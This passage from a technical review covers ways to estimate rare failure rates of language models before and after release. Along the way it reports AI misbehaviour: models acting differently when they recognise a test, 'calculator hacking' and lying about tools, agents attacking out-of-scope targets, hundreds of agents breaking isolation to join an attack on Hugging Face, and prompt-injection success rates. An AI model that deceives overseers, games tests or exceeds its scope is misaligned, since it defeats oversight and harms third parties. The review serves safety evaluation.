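2. Locate: sample a small batch at each of many positions and measure how far the answers' probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its shape helps to predict where the log failure rate is still roughly straight, and it requires no labels.
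3. Estimate: draw 1,024 new answers at the chosen position, label the failures and extrapolate to the target model.

A line normally requires measurements at two positions or more. ALE gets the slope from one, because token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as the position changes. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average slope of the log-probabilities of individual failing answers, weighted by how often they occur, and the sampled failures estimate that average. The forecast is

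target rate = measured rate × exp(−slope × distance)

In one of their cases, Qwen3-8B had to complete a function that compares two secret tokens. It failed if it wrote a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At position 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 answers (12%). The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from that position. With an illustrative slope of 1.6, its forecast failure rate would be about 0.000018. An error of 0.2 in that slope would change the forecast by a factor of three.

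Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with independent direct counts on 41 targets, each the failure rate of one version of Qwen3-8B on one coding prompt. Twenty-nine targets involved short expressions, and 12 involved complete functions from CWEval, a secure coding benchmark. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, and the median ratio was close to one. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts to measure directly. For the short expressions, the unlabeled scan took about 2,600 rollouts per case, in addition to the roughly 1,000 labeled rollouts.

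The comparison below includes two forms of importance sampling. One reweights ALE's own batch, and the other uses a labeled pilot to choose a better position with the selection rule from Angell and colleagues. The typical error is the median factor by which an estimate missed, and the spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to count typically varied. A perfect score on both is 1.

| Estimator | Short expressions: error | Spread | Functions: error | Spread |
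|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Importance sampling, labeled pilot | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

Importance sampling with a pilot was the most accurate method on short expressions, but it needed about four times as many labels. On complete functions, its typical errors were similar to ALE's, but it had many more large misses. ALE was also more accurate than a line through four positions, with a median error of 1.35 against 2.11 for the same number of labels.

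These figures cover only targets with at least five directly observed failures, because rarer ones had no reliable reference. The method also gives no estimate in some cases. In a separate run with stricter rules, it gave estimates for 43 of the 51 short-expression targets with any directly observed failures, and 39 of those estimates were within a factor of three. This is far more informative than using the labels for direct sampling, which found no failures in 1,024 rollouts for 30 of 49 targets. Rates this accurate could also serve as answers to seed questions for experts.

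### How the corrections go wrong

Extrapolation fails when the log failure rate bends between the measured position and the target. If the curvature has magnitude at most C over a distance Δ, the log of the estimate can be off by as much as CΔ²/2, in addition to sampling error. Even a curvature of 0.1 over 5.5 units can make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5. The failures in the batch can be used to estimate the curvature at the measured position, but not along the rest of the path.

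Measuring too close to the point where every answer fails is especially risky, because the failure rate has to level off there. On one CWEval task, the amplified model failed in 698 of 1,024 answers. Extrapolating from that batch would have overestimated the two target rates by factors of 11 and 71, while importance sampling was within 6%. Reichherzer and colleagues exclude such cases by giving no estimate when more than half the batch fails. They added this rule after collecting the direct counts for this task, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

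Importance sampling fails when amplification does not reproduce the failures that the target model makes. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the share of directly observed failures that also appeared, as the same program, among the amplified ones. For one encryption task the share was zero, and both importance sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low, while the ALE estimate was 31% too high. When the share was close to 100%, importance sampling was usually more accurate than ALE, which in one case was too high by a factor of five.

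A task that converts YAML files to JSON suggests why some failures are missing from the amplified samples. Fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe function for loading files. In the direct counts for two later versions of the model, every remaining failure used that safe function but failed the security test because the code did not catch an error. Reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back the unsafe function, so it may do little to reveal these remaining failures. ALE's estimate was close for one of these versions and about eight times too low for the other. Few or none of the exact failing programs appeared in the amplified samples, so the accurate estimate may be partly luck. Whether an uncaught error should count as a security failure is a question of labeling.

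Even when amplification produces plenty of failures, an estimate can be far too low if the sample misses one answer that should supply most of it. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the sampling position further from the target models. At an offset of 2 units, all 35 importance sampling estimates were within a factor of three. At 3 units, the median error was still only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99% of that estimate at the previous position, and it did not appear in the new batch.

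### Reaching rarer events by training the altered model

Shifting activations and choosing settings require some examples of the failure, which may be unavailable when the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, instead trains the altered model using a score that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely, so the model can learn from answers that do not fail. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, and importance sampling is then used to estimate the original model's failure rate.

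Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. This allowed them to compute accurate reference values, because the model assigns the token a probability at each position until it appears. The sum of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears.

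For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers, about 1,100 samples from the trained model were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while direct sampling would need about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 samples per event, but the method was still more than 800 times as efficient in computing time. Direct sampling takes less computing for common events. At a probability of 0.0026, the method used about 60 times as much for one estimate.

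The savings were smaller on Gemma-2 and for more complex events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the largest saving after accounting for training was a factor of 11. The training signal was also unusually good, because the tester knew exactly which tokens to make more likely. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, a score might capture only some of the ways the failure can happen. Importance sampling would then miss the others, yet the observed weights might look stable.

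### Splitting a rare event into stages

A rare probability can also be the product of several larger ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use a series of nested events F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each closer to failure than the one before:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1})

SCARCE works in stages. At each stage, it keeps the 10% of samples that score closest to known failures and generates new samples within that group. The scores come from the internal representations of a model that judges the answers. Multiplying the probabilities of five stages, each 0.1, gives 0.00001. At 20,000 samples per stage, the five stages take about 100,000 samples.

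A high score is not the same as a failure, so the method needs a correction:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. If 0.02% of answers score highly, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, the failure rate is 0.015%.

Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates themselves were uncertain by about 28% either way. The correction depends on the type of attack. When they applied the precision and recall from one type to another, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they remeasured precision and recall.

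The attacks in the test succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The overall rate was low only because Wang and colleagues multiplied these success rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, as small as one in 1,000. The test therefore gives little evidence about attacks that almost never succeed. If no stage overestimates on average, SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This sets a lower limit on the true rate, but safety decisions usually require an upper limit.

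Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also work in stages, but on partly written answers. They sample only from the original model. At intervals, they pause to copy the partial answers that look more likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's probability, so the estimate stays unbiased. The same samples can be reused for a different definition of failure, whereas an altered model built for one definition may miss failures under another.

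### What each method requires

The main methods differ in the access and data they need, and in how rare the events were in the tests.

| Method | What it needs | How it reaches failures | How it estimates | Lowest rates tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Model weights, examples of the behavior, labeled pilot | Shifts internal activations | Importance sampling | About 0.0001 |
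| Logit-path extrapolation | A less safe version of the model | Blends the two models | Line through several measured rates | About 0.00001 (ranking only) |
| ALE | Versions before and after fine-tuning | Extends the path back past the earlier version | Slope from one labeled batch | A few in 100,000 |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights, a suitable training signal | Trains an altered model | Importance sampling | One in a billion (mostly token events) |
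| SCARCE | A judge model's internals, labeled failures | Keeps the samples closest to failure | Product of stage probabilities, then calibration | About 0.0001 (with an assumed share of attackers) |

The accuracy figures are harder to compare because the studies use different measures, and this is a particular problem when a method estimates zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that Wu and Hilton's error measures are undefined at zero. Yang and colleagues count a zero estimate as an infinite error, which properly penalizes a method for finding no failures.

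Access is the main practical obstacle. ALE, for example, needs the full next-token probabilities of both versions of the model for the same text. Developers have these for their own models, but outside testers usually have them only for open-weight models. All the tests used fairly small models, and most used short answers. Importance sampling is harder with longer answers because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of almost 14,000. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations but did not test it on either.

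## What estimates from tests leave out

An estimate that is accurate for the test can still be wrong for deployment. More test queries reduce the statistical error from relying on a few extreme observations, but they don't help if users, attackers or the model behave differently after release, if the grader mislabels answers, or if nobody has defined the failure that matters. Comparing forecasts with rates measured after release shows how large some of these errors are.

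### Predicted and observed rates

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such a comparison at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Later, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after release but before looking at the outcomes. These are six of the 20 results, in failures per 100,000 replies:

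| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were too low. The worst was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than this assumption for eight.

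To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This kept the users the same, so any large gap from the observed rate had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently. Such differences caused most of the biggest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The lowest observed rate among these behaviors was about 2 per 100,000, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate such forecasts are for much rarer failures.

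### Changes in users and tasks

A small change in how a model is used can greatly change its failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary chats and once in a thousand agentic tasks, in which it uses tools to carry out work. If 1% of uses are agentic, the overall rate is about 11 per million. If that share rises to 5%, the rate becomes about 51 per million, although the model hasn't changed. An estimate from tests that matched the earlier mix would then be too low. After a shift toward safer uses, it would be too high.

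Old conversations can still be informative. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from the public data were least accurate for behaviors connected with agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviors than for the rest. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment behaviors, including these six, so only the direction of the difference is safe to rely on.

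Usage also changes between one release and the next. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. Developers can detect a shift by repeating the simulation on newer conversations and by tracking the share of each kind of use, but only for uses that the data include. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all use through OpenAI's programming interface.

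### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. Real attackers learn from refusals, change their approach and share what works. A forecast based on a fixed set of attacks will therefore usually be too low for determined attackers.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed even if the attacker learns nothing from failures. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally vulnerable, each attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But some scenarios may resist every attempt, so testers should measure how the chance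 of success grows with the number of attempts instead of calculating it from one average.

OpenAI also used attackers that probe the model over several turns and adjust their strategy. It counted the model as successful only if the model resisted all n attacks. Testing with attackers that played no part in the model's training helps show whether its defenses work only against familiar methods. A rising success rate for new attackers suggests that the original estimate was too low.

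Tests can also exaggerate the risk in ordinary use. OpenAI builds some of its prompt sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that failure rates on those sets do not represent average traffic.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will fail less often in tests than in deployment. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of records from various traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

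Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the task. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 could identify 99.99% of records as tests, but its written reasoning mentioned being tested in only 26.8%. The difference matters for any correction. Suppose that a model never fails when it recognizes a test, and that recognition is unrelated to how risky the case is. If it recognizes a share a of the cases, then

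rate when unaware = measured rate / (1 − a)

The measured rate is too low by a factor of 1.4 when a = 0.268 and by a factor of 10,000 when a = 0.9999. These are extreme assumptions, but they show how little a test can reveal when the model might recognize nearly every case.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes more direct evidence from experiments on the model's internals. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with test recognition, misaligned behavior increased, especially cooperation with human misuse. This suggests that recognizing tests had been lowering the measured rate of misaligned behavior, although altering a model's internals may have other effects too.

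Some recent models recognize tests more often than earlier ones. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Realistic simulations reduce this problem but don't remove it. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed awareness of a test, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. OpenAI checked its comparison with the previous model by removing every task on which either model showed awareness. Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, close to the 53% reduction on all tasks. This check misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so.

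Tests can also overstate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated before it attacked out-of-scope targets. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated. But other developers' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before taking out-of-scope actions, so the same reasoning could cause failures in deployment.

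### Errors in labeling failures

Automated graders make it possible to check a million answers, but small grading errors can overwhelm a rare failure. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. In a million answers, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
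| Good answers | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The flagged rate is about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If s is the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then in principle the analyst can recover the true rate p:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

The formula requires very precise knowledge of f, the share of good answers that the grader flags. If the grader flags 0.099% of good answers and the analyst assumes 0.1%, the estimated failure rate is negative.

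Human review works better because it removes the false flags one by one. Reviewers who check all 1,009 flags and make no mistakes will confirm nine failures, giving a rate of 9 per million. Checking a random 100 flags would leave about a 39% chance of finding none of the nine. Even if reviewers check every flag, wrongly confirming 1% of the false ones would add ten failures and roughly double the estimate.

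Reviewing the flagged answers can't find the tenth failure, because the grader never flagged it. A random check of 10,000 unflagged answers has a 1% chance of including it. If the check finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 missed failures per million, which is 30 times the true rate of all failures.

Developers can estimate how many failures a grader misses by adding known failures to the data and counting how many it catches. If it catches 90% of them, nine confirmed failures imply a total of ten. However, planted failures may be more obvious than natural ones. If the grader catches only 30% of natural failures, nine confirmed failures imply a total of 30. Another grader that works differently can find some of the missed failures, but both may miss the same subtle ones.

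These errors also affect comparisons between forecasts and deployment. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a failure that the graders always miss would be absent from both rates. Close agreement shows that the simulation reproduced what the graders would flag in deployment, which may differ from the true failure rate. For the rarest behaviors, false flags could make up much of the count. In OpenAI's monitoring of coding tasks, for example, every highest-severity flag so far has been a false positive or part of a synthetic test.

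### Failures that occur together

Aggregate risk calculations usually treat uses as independent, but copies of a model share the same weights and often the same instructions and tools. One fault can therefore affect many copies at once.

Suppose a system is used a million times a day and has a failure rate of one in a million. If failures are independent, there will be at least one on 63% of days and rarely more than a few. If failures instead come in bursts of 1,000, with one burst every 1,000 days on average, the failure rate is the same, but a 30-day trial has a 97% chance of finding no failures. Assuming independence would then overstate the chance of any failure on a given day and greatly understate the chance of a day with very many failures.

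Correlation also makes a clean test less informative. If the runs come in groups of m, and any two runs in the same group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100,000 runs in groups of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01 between runs within each group, the effective sample size is about 9,100. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.00003 to about 0.00033. Analysts can look for clustering by comparing failure counts across days or batches. For rare independent failures at a constant rate, the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean, so a much larger variance suggests a shared cause or a changing rate.

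Some failures occur only when several copies of an AI interact. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Together they did things that none could have done alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

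A per-query failure rate does not describe such an event, because the chance that an agent joins depends on how many others are running and whether they can communicate. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss the risk entirely. The 700 agents also count as one observation, rather than 700 independent ones, when estimating how often such incidents happen.

OpenAI has since tested how single agents respond to a simulated message board containing improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. The test measures one step toward a collective failure, but not what a large group of agents would do.

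### Failures that nobody defined

A grader that looks for 20 behaviors gives no estimate for a twenty-first, so an overall failure rate based on a fixed list tends to be too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption is reasonable for equipment with well-understood parts, but much less so for general-purpose AI.

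Open-ended audits can search for unfamiliar behavior, and Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new type would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would always notice a type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing any of them below 5%, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an average of about 20 appearances, so with 700,000 conversations the threshold is

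20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.000029

The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new type of failure. Under these assumptions, any type it missed should occur fewer than about 29 times per million conversations. If a failure is already defined and the grader never misses it, a sample of the same size with no instances of it would give a limit of about 4 per million.

The assumption that the audit notices every type that appears ten times is hard to test. Williams and colleagues found that the method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behavior, and it was fairly common and already known to them.

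### Where expert judgment could help

Experts are most likely to help by predicting changes in use. Product staff may know that a new feature will attract more agentic tasks, and the analyst can check their forecasts within months. Security specialists can estimate how many attempts a skilled attacker will need, and the analyst can check those estimates against later attacks.

Engineers can identify shared tools, updates and communication channels that would make copies of a model fail together, but their estimates of how often this will happen are harder to check because there have been few major incidents. Expert opinion about test recognition is also hard to check. Specialists can judge how far an experiment on a model's internals applies to deployment, but nobody can directly observe how the model would have behaved in the same test if it had not recognized it as a test.

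Grading errors need mainly to be measured. Human experts are valuable for reviewing flagged answers and writing realistic failures to plant, but their guess about what share of failures a grader catches is a poor substitute for testing it.

Undefined failures are the hardest to estimate. Experts can suggest new types to look for, and past releases roughly show how often new types appear. Williams and colleagues, for instance, knew of one significant example in ChatGPT across four GPT-5-series deployments. But experts can't reliably estimate the rate of a failure they haven't imagined. An investigator of the July incident titled an essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" only after developers had disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

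## Choosing experts and questions, and how accurate AI experts have been

Expert elicitation turns what people know about a system and its users into numbers. An analyst chooses a panel, gives its members the same evidence, asks them precisely worded questions and records their answers as probability distributions. Several groups have used panels to estimate AI risks, but they have seldom tested their experts on questions with known answers.

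### Recruiting and preparing a panel

A panel on rare AI failures needs to know how the model behaves and how a failure would cause harm in a particular setting, but few people know both. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues organized for 22 specialists, participants thought that meaningful estimates require both kinds of knowledge. They also discussed superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events, as a partial substitute, but some doubted that this skill would extend to highly technical questions.

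Few of the experts an analyst invites will take part. For a study at the research organization SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). The work can take up to a month part-time, so those who accept may not be typical of their field. A developer's own engineers know things nobody else does, but they have a stake in the answer, so some panelists should come from outside the developer.

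*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI prepares its experts. They receive historical rates, incident reports, similar past cases, forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. Such exercises usually show people how often the truth falls outside the ranges they give. For a rare AI failure, experts should also be given the number of test runs, any tail extrapolation, the grader's error rates and planned changes to the product.

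Most AI panels have used a form of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and then answer again. SaferAI uses a variant called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). The protocol adds a moderated discussion between the two rounds and combines the second answers mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree.

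### Breaking a failure into steps

Nobody has much experience of events that happen once in a million uses, but experts may be able to judge a chain of more common events. Suppose the failure is a coding agent deleting a customer's data without permission. An expert might judge that the agent has the necessary access in 1 task in 100, that it wrongly tries to delete something in 1 in 200 of those tasks, and that the safeguards miss 1 in 50 of those attempts. The failure rate is then

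1/100 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1/1,000,000

Each estimate has to be conditional on the earlier steps. A badly configured project might cause both the wrong decision and the missing safeguard. Safeguards might then miss 1 in 5 of the attempts that matter here, even if they miss only 1 in 50 attempts of all kinds. Using 1 in 50 would make the estimated failure rate ten times too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current risk models assume independence.

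Errors also multiply, so an expert who overestimates each of three steps by a factor of two will overestimate the failure rate by a factor of eight. A detailed chain can leave out routes to failure that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgment. For this reason, Murray and colleagues avoid splitting a step when data already exist on its overall outcome. Analysts can also ask experts for the overall rate separately and investigate if it differs greatly from the product of the steps.

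SaferAI tested, on a small scale, whether an expert would notice bad numbers. The researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing an implausible number is easier than supplying an accurate one.

### Asking for percentiles of a rate

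The analyst should ask each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the failure rate. The expert gives the true rate a 5% chance of being below the first value, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 5% chance of being above the third. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe a study in which 22 specialists gave the same percentiles for the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level.

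A single number is ambiguous when the uncertainty is large. Suppose an expert's three percentiles are 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. These summaries all describe the same belief:

| Summary of the expert's belief | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Most likely value (on an ordinary scale) | About 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Median | 1 in a million |
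| Mean | About 1 in 20,000 |

The mean is also the expert's probability that the next use will fail. It is about 50 times the median because the small chance of a high rate contributes most of the average. An expert asked for a "best guess" could reasonably give any of the three. In the cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to report the most likely value, and warn that averaging such values across experts is statistically unsound.

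For each quantity, SaferAI's experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. Asking every expert for the same fixed percentiles instead makes experts easier to compare, and the Classical Model uses those percentiles for scoring.

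### Wording questions about very small rates

Questions about rare failures should ask for counts, such as "how many failures in 10 million uses?" In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems such as finding the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. About 16% of answers followed Bayes' rule when the problems used probabilities, compared with 46% when they used counts of people. The experiment tested reasoning from given numbers, so it offers only indirect support for using counts to estimate an unknown rate.

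Counts can also mislead if the total changes from one question to the next. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second cancer's death rate is almost twice as high. An analyst should therefore use the same total in every question, such as failures per 10 million uses.

The answer scale should be logarithmic, with equal space for each tenfold change. An ordinary scale from 0 to 100% squeezes every rate below 1% into its first hundredth, so an expert can hardly distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. If a form accepts only whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. Familiar rates beside the scale can help experts place their answers, but these should cover the whole scale, because a few examples near one end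 could pull answers toward them.

### Seed questions for AI failures

A seed question should resemble the target question as closely as possible, and its answer must be unavailable to the panel. AI developers have three good sources:

- Unpublished rates from heavy sampling. A developer can sample millions of answers to a few prompts and keep the results private until the panel has answered.
- Withheld behaviors. If a developer has measured 20 kinds of misbehavior, it can show the panel 15 of the rates and ask about the other five.
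- Evaluations about to run. Nobody can leak a result that does not exist yet, but the analyst has to fix the grading rules in advance and wait for the answer.

A panel might receive these three seeds, followed by the target, and give three percentiles for each:

1. "We sampled 10 million answers to the attached coding prompt. How many per 10 million contained the attached security flaw?"
2. "The attached table gives the rates of 15 kinds of misbehavior in a million replies. What was the rate per 10 million of invented citations, as defined here?"
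3. "Next week we will run the new model on 200,000 past coding tasks. At what rate per 10 million will reviewers confirm that it deleted data without permission?"
4. Target: "In the first 90 days after release, at what rate per 10 million coding tasks will the model delete data without permission and then conceal it?"

A real panel would need more seed questions than this. The analyst should draw them at random from a larger pool, because choosing only surprising results would make every expert seem less accurate than they are.

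The answer to a seed question must also be known precisely. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs with direct sampling. The amplification methods developed in 2026 need far fewer runs, but their estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Those estimates can serve as seed answers only if the error is small compared with the ranges the experts give.

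Most seed questions will therefore concern events much more common than the target, and skill at judging 1-in-1,000 events may not carry over to 1-in-a-million events, which can have different causes. A flaw that appears in one answer in 1,000 may be an ordinary coding mistake, while a one-in-a-million failure may require an unusual combination of tools, instructions and user behavior. Experts also get regular feedback on common failures and almost none on very rare ones.

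A modest bias can also grow as failures become rarer. For example, an expert might be accurate at 1 in 1,000 but lower the estimate only fivefold for each further tenfold drop in the true rate. At a true rate of 1 in a million, this expert would estimate 1 in 125,000, which is eight times too high.

Analysts can look for this pattern by using seeds with rates of about 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the experts' errors grow as the events get rarer, analysts have a reason to widen the experts' ranges for the target. If the errors stay the same, analysts have more reason to trust the panel, but its accuracy between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 remains untested.

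### How AI researchers have used expert panels

In SaferAI's small first trial, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%. The experts considered five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each exercise, they assumed it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve and gave a single probability that the group would succeed. They had 15 minutes per exercise, including a five-minute discussion.

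Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and 7 finished. The researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question. The remaining estimates of the chance of success were 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth task, the first group's final answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both of the second group's were 33%. The first group thought that skill at such hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited technical ability. The second thought that real malware work was too messy for isolated exercises to be very informative. Discussion narrowed the first group's answers on the easiest task from 27–35% to 28–29%, but this agreement does not show that the answers were accurate. The study had no seed questions, so the researchers could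 not tell which group deserved more weight.

The later SaferAI study covered nine kinds of cyberattack, but the human panel estimated only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. The questions asked for ranges as well as best guesses, which was a clear improvement on the pilot. But one expert gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, and another gave the same answer at every capability level.

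In this study, Murray and colleagues did not score their experts on known answers either, and they weighted them equally. They did check whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A high value suggests that an expert takes disagreement seriously, but the researchers note that the whole group could still be far from the truth. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

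The largest study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts on a broader question in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic institutions. For 18 of the risks, the experts gave this level an average probability of at least 10% if nobody took further precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

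The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies, so the study does not establish how accurate its experts are. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Uncalibrated averages alone cannot support that conclusion.

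The method may have raised the averages in two ways. Someone with little idea of the answer may spread probability fairly evenly over the five levels, which would put about 20% on catastrophe. A minority with very high estimates can also raise the mean substantially. If 80 experts answer 0.1% and 20 answer 50%, the mean is about 10%, although the median is 0.1%.

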